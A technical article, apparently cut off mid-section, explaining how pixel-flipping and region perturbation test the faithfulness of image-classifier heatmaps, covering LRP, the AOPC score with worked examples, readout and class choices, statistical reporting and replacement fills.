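# Pixel-flipping and region perturbation: testing relevance heatmaps by removing pixels

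## What the test asks, and the first experiment on handwritten digits

Pixel-flipping tests relevance heatmaps, the coloured overlays that mark which parts of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The tester removes an image's pixels in order of heatmap score, highest first, and records the model's output as the image degrades. If the heatmap identifies the pixels the output depends on, the output should fall quickly. Region perturbation does the same with small patches instead of single pixels.

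Bach, Binder and colleagues devised the test in 2015 to check their new heatmap method. They ran it on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. An extension to colour photographs followed the same year.

### Scores and heatmaps

The models here are mostly image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one number for each possible class: a score for "3", a score for "8", and so on. This raw score, or logit, can be any real number. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret it as the amount of evidence for or against the class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

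$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's probability can change while its score stays the same. If a classifier has two classes with scores 5 and 3, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to 0 raises that probability to 0.99. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores for this reason. Removing pixels can also lower a class's probability by raising another class's score, with no loss of evidence for the first class.

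A heatmap gives each pixel of an image a score for one class. The same handwritten 3 therefore has different heatmaps for the classes "3" and "8". Six methods of computing heatmaps recur in the literature on removal tests.

- Gradient saliency scores a pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in that pixel.
- Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to look inside image networks, runs the layers in reverse from a chosen activation back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way.
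- Occlusion, from the same paper, slides a grey square across the image and scores each position by how far the probability of the class falls.
- Integrated Gradients, due to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline (for images, usually a black one) to the actual image and multiplies each pixel's total by its distance from the baseline.
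- Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum, which gives a coarse heatmap; Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it is all shared out over the pixels.

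These methods measure somewhat different things. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, follows common usage in describing a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", and rightly puts the phrase in quotation marks. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) object that a gradient shows which change would make the image more or less like a car, not which parts of the current image are evidence for a car.

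LRP aims at the latter, and since the first flipping experiment used it, its rule deserves a closer look. Suppose neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below fed it the amount $a_i w_{ik}$, an activation times a weight. In the basic version of the rule, neuron $i$ receives back

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If $k$ holds a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. Repeating this down to the pixels keeps the sum of all pixel scores equal to the output score. A positive pixel score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

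### Faithful and convincing are different things

Heatmaps from different methods often disagree about the same image while looking equally sensible, so someone has to decide which to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had tended to conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. As an example of the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of that prediction.

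Human judgement can't establish whether a heatmap is faithful, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. Showing that heatmaps make users better at some task doesn't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would carry no information about which words the model had relied on.

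A heatmap can be tested by changing the input. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that if some parts of the input matter more than others, as the heatmap indicates, then erasing the high-scoring parts should change the output and erasing the low-scoring parts should not. Pixel-flipping is a test of this type. They point out, without endorsing it, the underlying assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another. This assumption can fail. For example, if a network recognises a bicycle from either wheel, removing one wheel hardly changes the score, but removing the other as well makes it collapse, even though both wheels are equally important.

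So a removal test gives indirect evidence about faithfulness, and other indirect tests rest on other assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Why the outline of the object is the wrong answer key

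A simpler test is to compare the heatmap with the object in the picture, using existing data sets with hand-drawn boxes or outlines. A heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog seems correct. Simonyan and colleagues turned saliency maps into object boxes and entered them in a 2013 localisation contest, where they got 46.4% of images wrong with five guesses per image. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright area of each Grad-CAM heatmap and got 56.5% wrong with one guess, against 61.1% for gradient saliency on the same network. They also used the "pointing game", which counts a hit when the hottest point of the heatmap lies on the object.

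These measures are fair tests of how well a heatmap finds objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues assessed faithfulness separately. They go wrong as measures of faithfulness, as a handwritten 3 shows. A 3 differs from an 8 mostly in the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes closing its loops. In the LRP heatmaps of Bach and colleagues, that gap appears as evidence for "3" in the heatmap for "3" and as evidence against "8" in the heatmap for "8". The open top of a 4 is likewise evidence against "9". Comparing such a heatmap with an outline of the digit would lower its score for marking these blank pixels as relevant, because the outline gives them all a value of zero.

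The outline also fails on the pixels it does include. Samek and colleagues compare two heatmaps of the same 3, one that covers the whole digit evenly and one that shows relevance. The even heatmap looks tidy, but its highlighted pixels alone are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9, so it explains nothing about the decision.

In photographs, a network may use an object's surroundings as evidence, which makes it hard to judge a heatmap by whether it marks the object. Bach and colleagues found that blue sky seemed to contribute to the class "airplane", and suggested that bottles could serve as evidence for a dining table. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients scored pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. In another example, a tabby cat on a road, the LRP heatmap marked the cat's fur and also the road surface beneath it,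 which has a similar colour and texture. If the network did use the road, a faithful heatmap has to show it, and a user looking for faults in the network would especially want to know. Scoring the heatmap against the cat's outline would then penalise it for correctly marking the road.

The heatmap might instead highlight the road because of an error in the heatmap method. The outline can't distinguish the two cases. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical evaluation that could separate errors of the model from errors of the heatmap method. They included removal tests in this criticism, since an altered image may also mislead the model, and turned to axioms instead.

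### Flipping the digits

Bach and colleagues ran their flipping experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Almost every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. They rescaled the values so that white became −1 and black became 1, then flipped pixels by multiplying their values by −1. A flip therefore erases ink from a black pixel or adds it to a white one.

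The rescaling makes the flip convenient and also lets white pixels carry evidence. Under the LRP rule above, a pixel receives relevance in proportion to its value times a weight, so a white pixel stored as 0 would contribute nothing and receive no relevance, even if its blankness mattered. Storing white as −1 avoids this. Bach and colleagues chose the range to encourage the network to build evidence on both colours.

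The network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training steps. During training, the digits were shifted by up to four pixels in each direction, so that the network would learn shapes and not fixed positions, and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks) was added at a level of 10%. The noise probably helped the test, because a digit with a few flipped pixels resembles the noisy training digits, at least until there are enough flips to form a pattern.

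Bach and colleagues computed an LRP heatmap for each image, flipped pixels in a chosen order, and plotted the mean prediction for the true class alongside those for one or more wrong classes. Most of the curves are averages over the test images of two digits, 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

The first test flipped only background pixels, starting with those that had the highest positive scores. The prediction for the true class fell quickly for both digits, and the network came to classify the threes as eights. This directly supports the argument about outlines, because the network's answer changed in the direction that the heatmap for "8" had implied, even though no part of the digit itself was altered.

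Next they flipped the highest-scored pixels anywhere in the image, not only in the background. The prediction for the true class again decreased sharply. For comparison, they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, the neutral pixels in the heatmap, and the prediction declined only very slowly. The gap between those two curves is the main result, because it means that the scores separate pixels that matter to this network from pixels that do not.

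A further experiment used the negative scores. For each 3 they computed the heatmap for the wrong class "8", and for each 4 the heatmap for "9", then flipped the lowest-scored pixels first, which removes the evidence against the wrong class. The prediction for the true class fell sharply in both cases. Over an intermediate range of flips the network classified the threes as eights, but the fours became a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

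To check that the results were not specific to threes and fours, Bach and colleagues averaged over all ten digits and compared the true class with the strongest wrong class. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the true class decline quickly and eventually lose to another class, while starting with pixels whose scores were near zero made it decline much more slowly. The same graph has curves for pixels picked at random, but the text compares only the two heatmap-based orders. It should have discussed random order too, because a heatmap is informative only if it beats that baseline. Samek and colleagues made random order the standard comparison in their 2015 follow-up on photographs.

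For single digits, Bach and colleagues sorted the pixels once, before any flipping, and then flipped 1% of the image at a time, about eight pixels, until the predicted class changed. When they flipped away from the predicted class, the prediction changed to the nearest class, which depended on the handwriting, so two sevens could end up with different labels, as could two eights. When they flipped towards a chosen wrong class, the altered digits also looked plausible to people. A 4, for instance, became rounder at its lower left end.

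The experiment tested LRP only against the pixels it scored as neutral, on one kind of image. Bach and colleagues presented flipping as a way to tell apart two heatmap methods that look equally good, but they included no second method here. A cruder heatmap, perhaps even one that marked only the ink, might also have produced a steep fall. Bach and colleagues called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and the method a starting point.

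They also conceded that digits have a mild bias towards their method. A classifier can learn such a geometric task well, and they expected better classifiers to yield more informative heatmaps. What a network learns is also more likely to match human knowledge for digits than for complex natural scenes. This second reason is more serious than "mild" suggests. On digits, a heatmap that looks right to a person will often be faithful too, so the experiment provides the least evidence about heatmaps whose appearance is misleading, which are the ones that need a test.

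Flipping is also harder to define for photographs, because their pixels, unlike black-and-white ones, have no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues suggested that photographs might need masks specific to each category, because a grey box that hides a flower well will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

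## Region perturbation and the AOPC score, step by step

Samek and colleagues extended the digit test to photographs in a 2015 preprint, followed by a journal version in 2017. They overwrote small patches of the image with random values and summarized the resulting curve as one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Researchers still use the score, for example in *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents.

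### The procedure

The tester needs a trained model, a heatmap for each test image and a rule for overwriting a region. The tester then overwrites regions in order from most to least relevant, which is called most relevant first (MoRF).

1. Divide the image into equal squares that do not overlap, and score each square from the heatmap, for instance by adding up its pixel scores.
2. Rank the squares from the highest score to the lowest.
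3. Run the model on the intact image and record its output for the class that the heatmap explains.
4. Overwrite the top-ranked square.
5. Run the model on the altered image and record the output for the same class.
6. Overwrite the next square, leave the earlier ones overwritten, and run the model again. Continue for a fixed number of squares.
7. If the fill is random, repeat steps 4 to 6 with fresh values and average the outputs.
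8. Average the drops in output over the steps, and then over all test images.

The tester ranks the regions using the heatmap of the intact image and does not recompute it as regions are removed. Removed regions stay removed, whereas the occlusion method hides one position at a time and restores it before moving on. For the bicycle that a network recognises from either wheel, occlusion therefore reveals almost nothing, while cumulative removal lowers the score once the second wheel is gone.

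### The formula

Let $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ be the locations of the squares in ranked order. The altered images follow from a recursion:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and $g$ is the function that overwrites the square at $r_k$. The score is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(0)}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

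where $f$ is the model's output for the chosen class, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets with the subscript $p(x)$ stand for the average over all images in the data set. Each term in the sum is the total drop since the start, not the drop caused by the latest removal. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero, but it counts as one of the $L+1$ points on the curve.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) leaves out step 0 and divides by the number of removals, $L$, which multiplies every score by $(L+1)/L$. The ranking of heatmaps stays the same, but scores computed with and without step 0 are not directly comparable.

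For a single image the formula simplifies. The original output $f(x)$ appears in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\text{AOPC} = f(x) - \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}\right)$$

The second part is the mean height of the perturbation curve, which is the area under it when the horizontal axis has length one. Since $f(x)$ is the same for every heatmap of that image, the heatmap with the largest AOPC always has the smallest area under the curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) derives the same relation for the deletion score, a later measure that uses the area under the curve directly. The relation also holds for averages over a data set, as long as the model, images, fill and removal steps stay the same.

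The way the tester computes the area can matter slightly. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last points of the curve half the weight of the others. This doesn't change the ranking of heatmaps if removal covers the whole image with a fixed fill, because all the curves for an image then share both endpoints. If removal stops earlier, the last points differ, and two heatmaps with close scores can swap ranks.

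### Four regions, two orders

Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, and the heatmap ranks them in that order. The model's output for the class is 0.9 on the intact image. The table shows the outputs as we perturb the regions in this order and in reverse.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

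In the heatmap's order, the drops from the original output are 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. They add up to 2.6, and dividing by the five points gives an AOPC of 0.52. The shortcut gives the same result, since the mean of the curve is 0.38 and 0.9 − 0.38 = 0.52. In the reverse order, the drops are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 1.4 / 5 = 0.28. The difference between the two AOPCs, 0.24, is also a score, called the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC).

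Both orders end at 0.1, because both remove everything. What separates them is when the output falls. Writing $d_k$ for the fall caused by the $k$-th removal alone, the sum rearranges to

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} (L+1-k)\, d_k$$

With four regions, a fall at the first removal counts four times, a fall at the second counts three times, and so on. Removing regions in the heatmap's order gives falls of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the sum is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.6, as before. If a removal raises the output, $d_k$ is negative and the score goes down.

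AOPC uses only the heatmap's ranking of the regions, not the sizes of their scores. Suppose one heatmap gives regions A to D the scores 10, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7. Both receive the same AOPC, although A is by far the most important region in the first and all four are nearly equal in the second. AOPC therefore can't be used to decide which of the two describes the model better.

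### The first comparison on photographs

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, deconvolution and gradient saliency (which they call sensitivity analysis) with a random order of removal. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets. ILSVRC2012, part of the ImageNet collection, mostly shows objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places show scenes such as rooms and landscapes. They classified the object images with a ready-made ImageNet network and the scenes with another network trained on MIT Places, and left both networks unchanged.

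Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. They replaced its pixels with values drawn at random from a uniform distribution, because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They removed the first 100 squares, 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They used 5,040 images as a compromise between coverage and computing time, which meant about five million runs of the model for one heatmap method on one data set. Two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

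LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution came second, clearly above random order, and gradient saliency came last. Samek and colleagues tried two LRP rules with the settings from the digit experiments, without tuning them, and both performed similarly. The ranking also held when they ran the networks in training mode, with dropout switching off random units.

On SUN397, gradient saliency scored below the random baseline, so the regions it ranked highest mattered less to the output than randomly chosen regions. On MIT Places, with the same network, gradient saliency clearly beat random order, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the network having been trained on MIT Places. SUN397 images lay outside its training data, where the gradient describes local variations in a function that training had not properly shaped. They expected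 LRP and deconvolution to be less affected because those methods capture more global features of the image.

This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and ran no separate experiment to check it. It also raises a problem for the test, because all the measured outputs come from images with 100 squares of random noise, and such images are unlike the training data whichever data set they come from.

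The ranking is mainly of historical interest. It is based on two networks and one fill, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings by deletion and insertion scores depend heavily on the fill. Samek and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, since they included Bach and Binder, who devised LRP. They denied that the test favoured LRP, arguing that the test does not rely on LRP's conservation rule. Their choice of untuned settings supports this claim to some extent.

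AOPC scores were higher on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene data sets. Samek and colleagues attributed this partly to less cluttered images, because a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere and removing random regions does nearly as well as following the heatmap. This comparison needs caution, though, because the study used a different network for ILSVRC2012, and AOPC depends on the size of the network's outputs.

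They also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and found that AOPC rose and fell with the network's accuracy during training. They suggested that AOPC could help judge a network without labelled test data. The correlation could also come from the formula, because a network usually becomes more confident as it trains. This raises $f(x)$ and leaves more room for the output to fall, even if the heatmaps rank regions no better than before.

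The procedure also works on models other than neural networks. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, applied it to Fisher vector classifiers, an older design that summarizes an image's local features statistically and scores the summary with a linear model. To perturb a region, they replaced its local features with random ones drawn from the same statistical model. The score again fell more steeply in LRP's order than in random orders. They also recorded the share of removal sequences in which the prediction changed sign at some point, which for a yes-or-no classifier means the decision changed.

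### What the random baseline adds

An AOPC of 0.52 means little without a comparison, since removing regions in random order also lowers the output. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted each method's AOPC minus the AOPC of random order. If both are computed on the same images, the original output cancels, leaving the average gap between the random curve and the heatmap's curve.

Comparing a method with a random-order baseline can change how it is judged. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used deletion scores, for which lower is better, on about 200 images. For two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and 0.544, while random orders scored 0.498 and 0.508. Grad-CAM therefore did no better than chance, though its scores alone would only have looked mediocre. Attention rollout, which follows a transformer's attention weights back to the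 input, scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random order.

But the conclusion about Grad-CAM depends on what the random baseline removes. Here it removed single pixels scattered over the whole image, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps tend to mark compact areas. Removing scattered pixels may disturb a convolutional network more than removing the same number in one block, which would make the baseline unusually hard to beat. Region perturbation reduces this problem because the random order and the heatmap's order both remove squares of the same size, but the heatmap's squares may still cluster.

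A single random order is also noisy, so *DocXEval* averages over several random permutations for each input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues scored a set of random orders and a Sobel edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines. The detector's maps resemble those of several heatmap methods but don't use the network, so if a method can't beat the detector, there is little evidence that it reflects how the network works.

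### Logit, probability or accuracy

Samek and colleagues describe $f$ as a score for the certainty that an object is present, without specifying whether it is a logit or a softmax probability. Later work uses both. Tomsett and colleagues read the formula as using the probability of the top class, while *MambaLRP* (2024) tracks the logit of the predicted class.

The choice matters because a class's probability can fall when only another class's score has risen. In the earlier two-class example, if removing a region raises the second class's score from 3 to 6, the first class's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.27 while its own score stays at 5. This drop appears in the probability curve but not in the logit curve. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the score before the softmax for this reason.

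Probabilities can also understate a loss in the class score. If two classes have scores of 20 and 10, the first has a probability of almost exactly 1. Removing a region that lowers its score to 12 cuts the score by 40%, but the probability only falls to 0.88, so the curve drops by about 12%.

Logits have a different weakness. If removal lowers every class's score by 3, the logit curve falls by 3, but the model's probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The right readout depends on what the heatmap is meant to explain. The logit of "dog" suits a heatmap of the evidence for "dog", but a heatmap of why the model chose "dog" over "cat" needs a readout that also includes the score for "cat".

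Accuracy is a third option. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores, and also follows an established protocol that removes regions from every test image and tracks the share of images the model still classifies correctly. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that accuracy can penalise a correct heatmap even for a linear classifier, where each pixel's contribution to a class is known exactly. For example, suppose two pixels contribute 6 and 5 to the correct class, and 7 and 1 to a rival class. The totals are 11 and 8, so the model classifies the image correctly.

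A correct heatmap for the winning class ranks the first pixel highest. Removing that pixel leaves logits of 5 against 1 and raises the probability of the winning class from 0.95 to 0.98, because the rival's logit falls even more. Removing the second pixel leaves 6 against 7, so the model misclassifies the image and the probability falls to 0.27. The heatmap with the pixels in the wrong order therefore scores higher on both accuracy and probability. Only the logit of the correct class falls further when the larger contributor is removed.

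It is less clear how often the choice between probabilities and logits changes a real comparison. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests heatmaps on models with a planted trigger, found that heatmap methods performed consistently whether it measured changes in probabilities or in logits. The output that the heatmap explained made more difference. Grad-CAM and related methods did better when they explained probabilities, while methods like Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Testers should therefore state both the output the heatmap explains and the output they recorded during removal.

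### Which class to follow

Samek and colleagues computed every heatmap for the class the network predicted, right or wrong, so the test needed no labels. The digit experiments tracked the true class instead. The two choices differ only on images the model gets wrong. On those images, the true class often starts with a low output that can't fall much further, and removing evidence for the wrong answer may even raise it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* avoids this problem by including only correctly classified images, but it therefore never tests heatmaps on the model's mistakes, where a developer may need them most.

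The class the tester picks must stay fixed throughout the removal. Shanklin and colleagues specify that it is the class the model predicts for the original input, and that the tester keeps recording its score even after the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and, after a few removals, gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05. A tester who records the highest probability would record 0.9 both times, while one who keeps following "dog" would record the drop to 0.05.

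Some yes-or-no models output a single logit, whose sign gives the decision. When the decision is negative, removing evidence for it raises the logit, so AOPC gives a good heatmap a negative score. For example, if the logit goes from −3 to −1, the drop $f(x) - f(x^{(k)})$ is −2. In an average over both kinds of decision, these negative scores would offset the positive scores of other good heatmaps. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), a study of models that classify brain recordings, adapts AOPC so that a move towards the decision boundary counts as success for both kinds of decision.

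### How many regions to remove

AOPC depends on the number of removals $L$, and the ranking of heatmaps can change as $L$ grows. In the four-region example, the heatmap's order scores 0.15 after one removal and its reverse scores 0. After two removals the scores are 0.33 and 0.03, and after all four they are 0.52 and 0.28. The gap shrinks at the end because the two curves must meet once all four regions are removed.

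Samek and colleagues deliberately stopped after perturbing 15.7% of the image because they cared about the highly relevant regions, not how a heatmap orders the rest. Stopping early favours methods that make the score fall quickly at first. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran pixel-flipping on two image networks. Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial decline, which then stalled. In one photograph of a dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the score, though the picture looked almost intact. Occlusion and LRP lowered the output more steadily until the evidence for the class was gone. A test that ends early would therefore rank Integrated Gradients first, but a longer one might not.

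Step sizes vary widely in current practice. *MambaLRP* removes the whole image in ten jumps of 10% each, while *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses 128 removal levels, up to 90% of the image. Large jumps save computing time but lose detail, because the order of pixels within one jump has no effect on the score. With 10% jumps, for example, two heatmaps that pick the same top 10% of pixels but rank them differently get the same score at the first jump.

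"AOPC" also means different things in different papers. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes a version common in work on text, AOPC(k), which removes the top k% of features once and averages the fall in probability over examples. It does not average over steps, so it is not an area. In the four-region example, this version gives 0.7 at 50% removal, compared with 0.52 for the full score.

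### Averaging over images and reporting uncertainty

With the plain formula, averaging the curves over all images and then computing AOPC gives the same result as computing AOPC for each image and then averaging. This changes if the tester first divides each curve by its image's original output, as *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* does to put images on a common scale.

Suppose two images have original logits of 10 and 2. Method P lowers them by an average of 6 and 0.2 over the removal steps, and method Q lowers them by 4 and 1.6. P has the higher AOPC, 3.1 against 2.8. If each drop is divided by the image's original logit, P's drops become 60% and 10%, an average of 35%, while Q's become 40% and 80%, an average of 60%, so Q ranks higher. The ranking changes because plain averages give the most weight to images with large outputs, while division weights images more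 equally. Division is unreliable when the original logit is close to zero, because it inflates small changes, or negative, because it reverses their sign.

A minority of extreme images can also distort the mean. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for a detector of AI-made images, one region-based method beat a random map by 2.36 on average, but its median advantage was −0.08 and it won on only 53 of 120 images. The interval around the mean advantage ran from −0.15 to 6.56, so the result could be due to chance.

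Such intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples images from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score thousands of times to see how much it varies. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples and draws the same images for every heatmap method. This removes the variation that arises because some images are harder than others for all methods. The paper also corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons, since a table with many methods will contain some apparent winners by luck.

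If several test cases come from the same photograph, the resampling should draw photographs rather than individual cases, because treating the cases as independent would make the intervals too narrow. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* does this for its 368 edits, some of which share a base image.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) instead uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each method with a random baseline, image by image. The test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. When the difference is significant, the paper also reports the median difference, which indicates whether the advantage is large enough to matter.

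None of these intervals covers every source of variation. Resampling images, for example, does not capture the variation from retraining the network. In the industrial inspection study, Grad-CAM's deletion scores for one architecture were 0.544, 0.514 and 0.519 across three training runs, a spread of 0.03. A difference of 0.01 between two methods on a single network would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

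A narrow interval around the mean also describes the method, not any particular heatmap. Tomsett and colleagues draw this distinction because people who act on a model's output usually have only one image and one heatmap. They found that the scores could vary greatly between images and were often unreliable for individual heatmaps, so a method with a high average AOPC can still produce an unfaithful heatmap for a given image.

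## What to put in place of the removed pixels

An image classifier takes a fixed grid of numbers, so a tester can't leave a pixel out. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, contrast this with text, where most classifiers accept a sentence with a word missing. To remove part of an image, the tester has to replace its pixels with other values, which the model also processes. If the output then falls, the cause may be the lost content, the new values, or both.

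Most fills fit one formula. Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 at the removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $z$ be an image of replacement values. The altered image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot z$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Fills differ in where $z$ comes from. The tester can compute it from the removed pixels themselves, from the pixels that remain, or from neither.

### Fills that reuse the removed content

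Bach and colleagues flipped the sign of each removed pixel in their digit experiments. Flipping every pixel of a digit produces a photographic negative, which a person can still read. The flip lowers the output because it reverses the pixel's evidence. In a linear model, a pixel that contributes 0.3 to the score contributes −0.3 after the flip, so the score falls by 0.6, whereas setting the pixel to 0 would lower it by only 0.3. The digit curves therefore measure the effect of reversing the evidence, which is larger than the effect of deleting it.

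Blurring replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a parameter $\sigma$ sets how far the average reaches. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, compare several fills for microscope images of tissue. They note that a blurred region disturbs the image less than a black one because it stays similar to its surroundings, but that blurring obscures the content without eliminating it. Because broad shapes and colours remain, the model can still recognise the blurred region, and a heatmap that correctly marks that region can then get a poor score.

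Filling a region with its own mean colour leaks information in the same way. LIME, which explains a prediction by switching segments of the image on and off and fitting a simple linear model to the results, uses this fill by default. Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they filled all segments but one with each segment's mean colour, the probability was still 77%, but when they used black, it dropped to 9%. Some segments, such as a blurred background, already have nearly uniform colour, so the fill barely changes them. Elsewhere, neighbouring segments have slightly different means, and the steps between them preserve the edges of the dog.

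A histogram fill draws colours from the image. Afshar and colleagues describe a version that samples a separate value for each removed pixel from the image's distribution of intensities. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) instead gives each region a single colour sampled from the image. The first version produces speckle and the second produces flat patches, so the test images can be quite different in two papers that both report a "histogram" fill. Both versions destroy shapes but keep some information about the palette, so a mostly green picture gets a mostly green fill.

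### Fills that ignore the image

Black and the mean colour are the usual constants, and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives both as examples in its definition of pixel-flipping. The mean colour is averaged over the whole data set, not the removed region, so it carries no information about what was there. A reported "zero" fill can be either constant. Zero is black in a raw image, but most pipelines subtract the data set's mean before the image reaches the network, and zero is then the mean colour.

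Filling removed regions with a constant colour erases their content and the edges between adjacent removed regions. It leaves an edge between removed and remaining pixels, and it adds a flat shape in that colour. Sokol and Flach point out that this fill assumes the model associates the colour with no class. The assumption often fails. Blücher and colleagues cite 2022 work by Jain and colleagues on missingness bias, the tendency of a fill to push a model towards particular classes whatever the image shows. In their example, removing many squares from a picture of a dog makes it resemble a checkerboard, which raises the classifier's probability for "checkerboard".

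Missingness bias distorts the perturbation curve even though the tester never records the probability of "checkerboard". The softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one, so a higher logit for "checkerboard" lowers the probability of "dog". The logit for "dog" avoids this effect, though the squares may lower it for other reasons.

Samek and colleagues used random noise so that a region's relevance would not depend on one particular replacement. This is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a single colour that happens to mean something to the network. But noise is less neutral than it sounds, because independent uniform values nearly always look like television static, and no realistic number of draws will produce fur, grass or a plain wall. Averaging over ten draws, as they did, reduces the chance effects of particular values but not the effect of static as a texture.

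A patch from another training image has natural content. Blücher and colleagues call it the best possible fill among those that ignore the remaining pixels, because it is drawn from the true distribution of image content. They still found that it made the model's confidence drop steeply. If the original image shows a dog, for example, the filled image is part dog and part something else, and the network can't use what remains of the dog.

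Filling the removed region with patches from other images also adds evidence for the classes in those images. If the patches come from a photograph of a duck, the probability of "duck" may rise. The tester can reduce this effect by averaging over many donor images, but the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of donors.

### Fills that continue the rest of the picture

Inpainting computes the fill from the pixels that remain. The difference from the previous group has an exact form. Write $x_S$ for the remaining pixels and $q$ for the distribution from which the tester draws the fill $z$. The model's output on the incomplete image is then an average over fills:

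$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[ f(x_S, z) \right]$$

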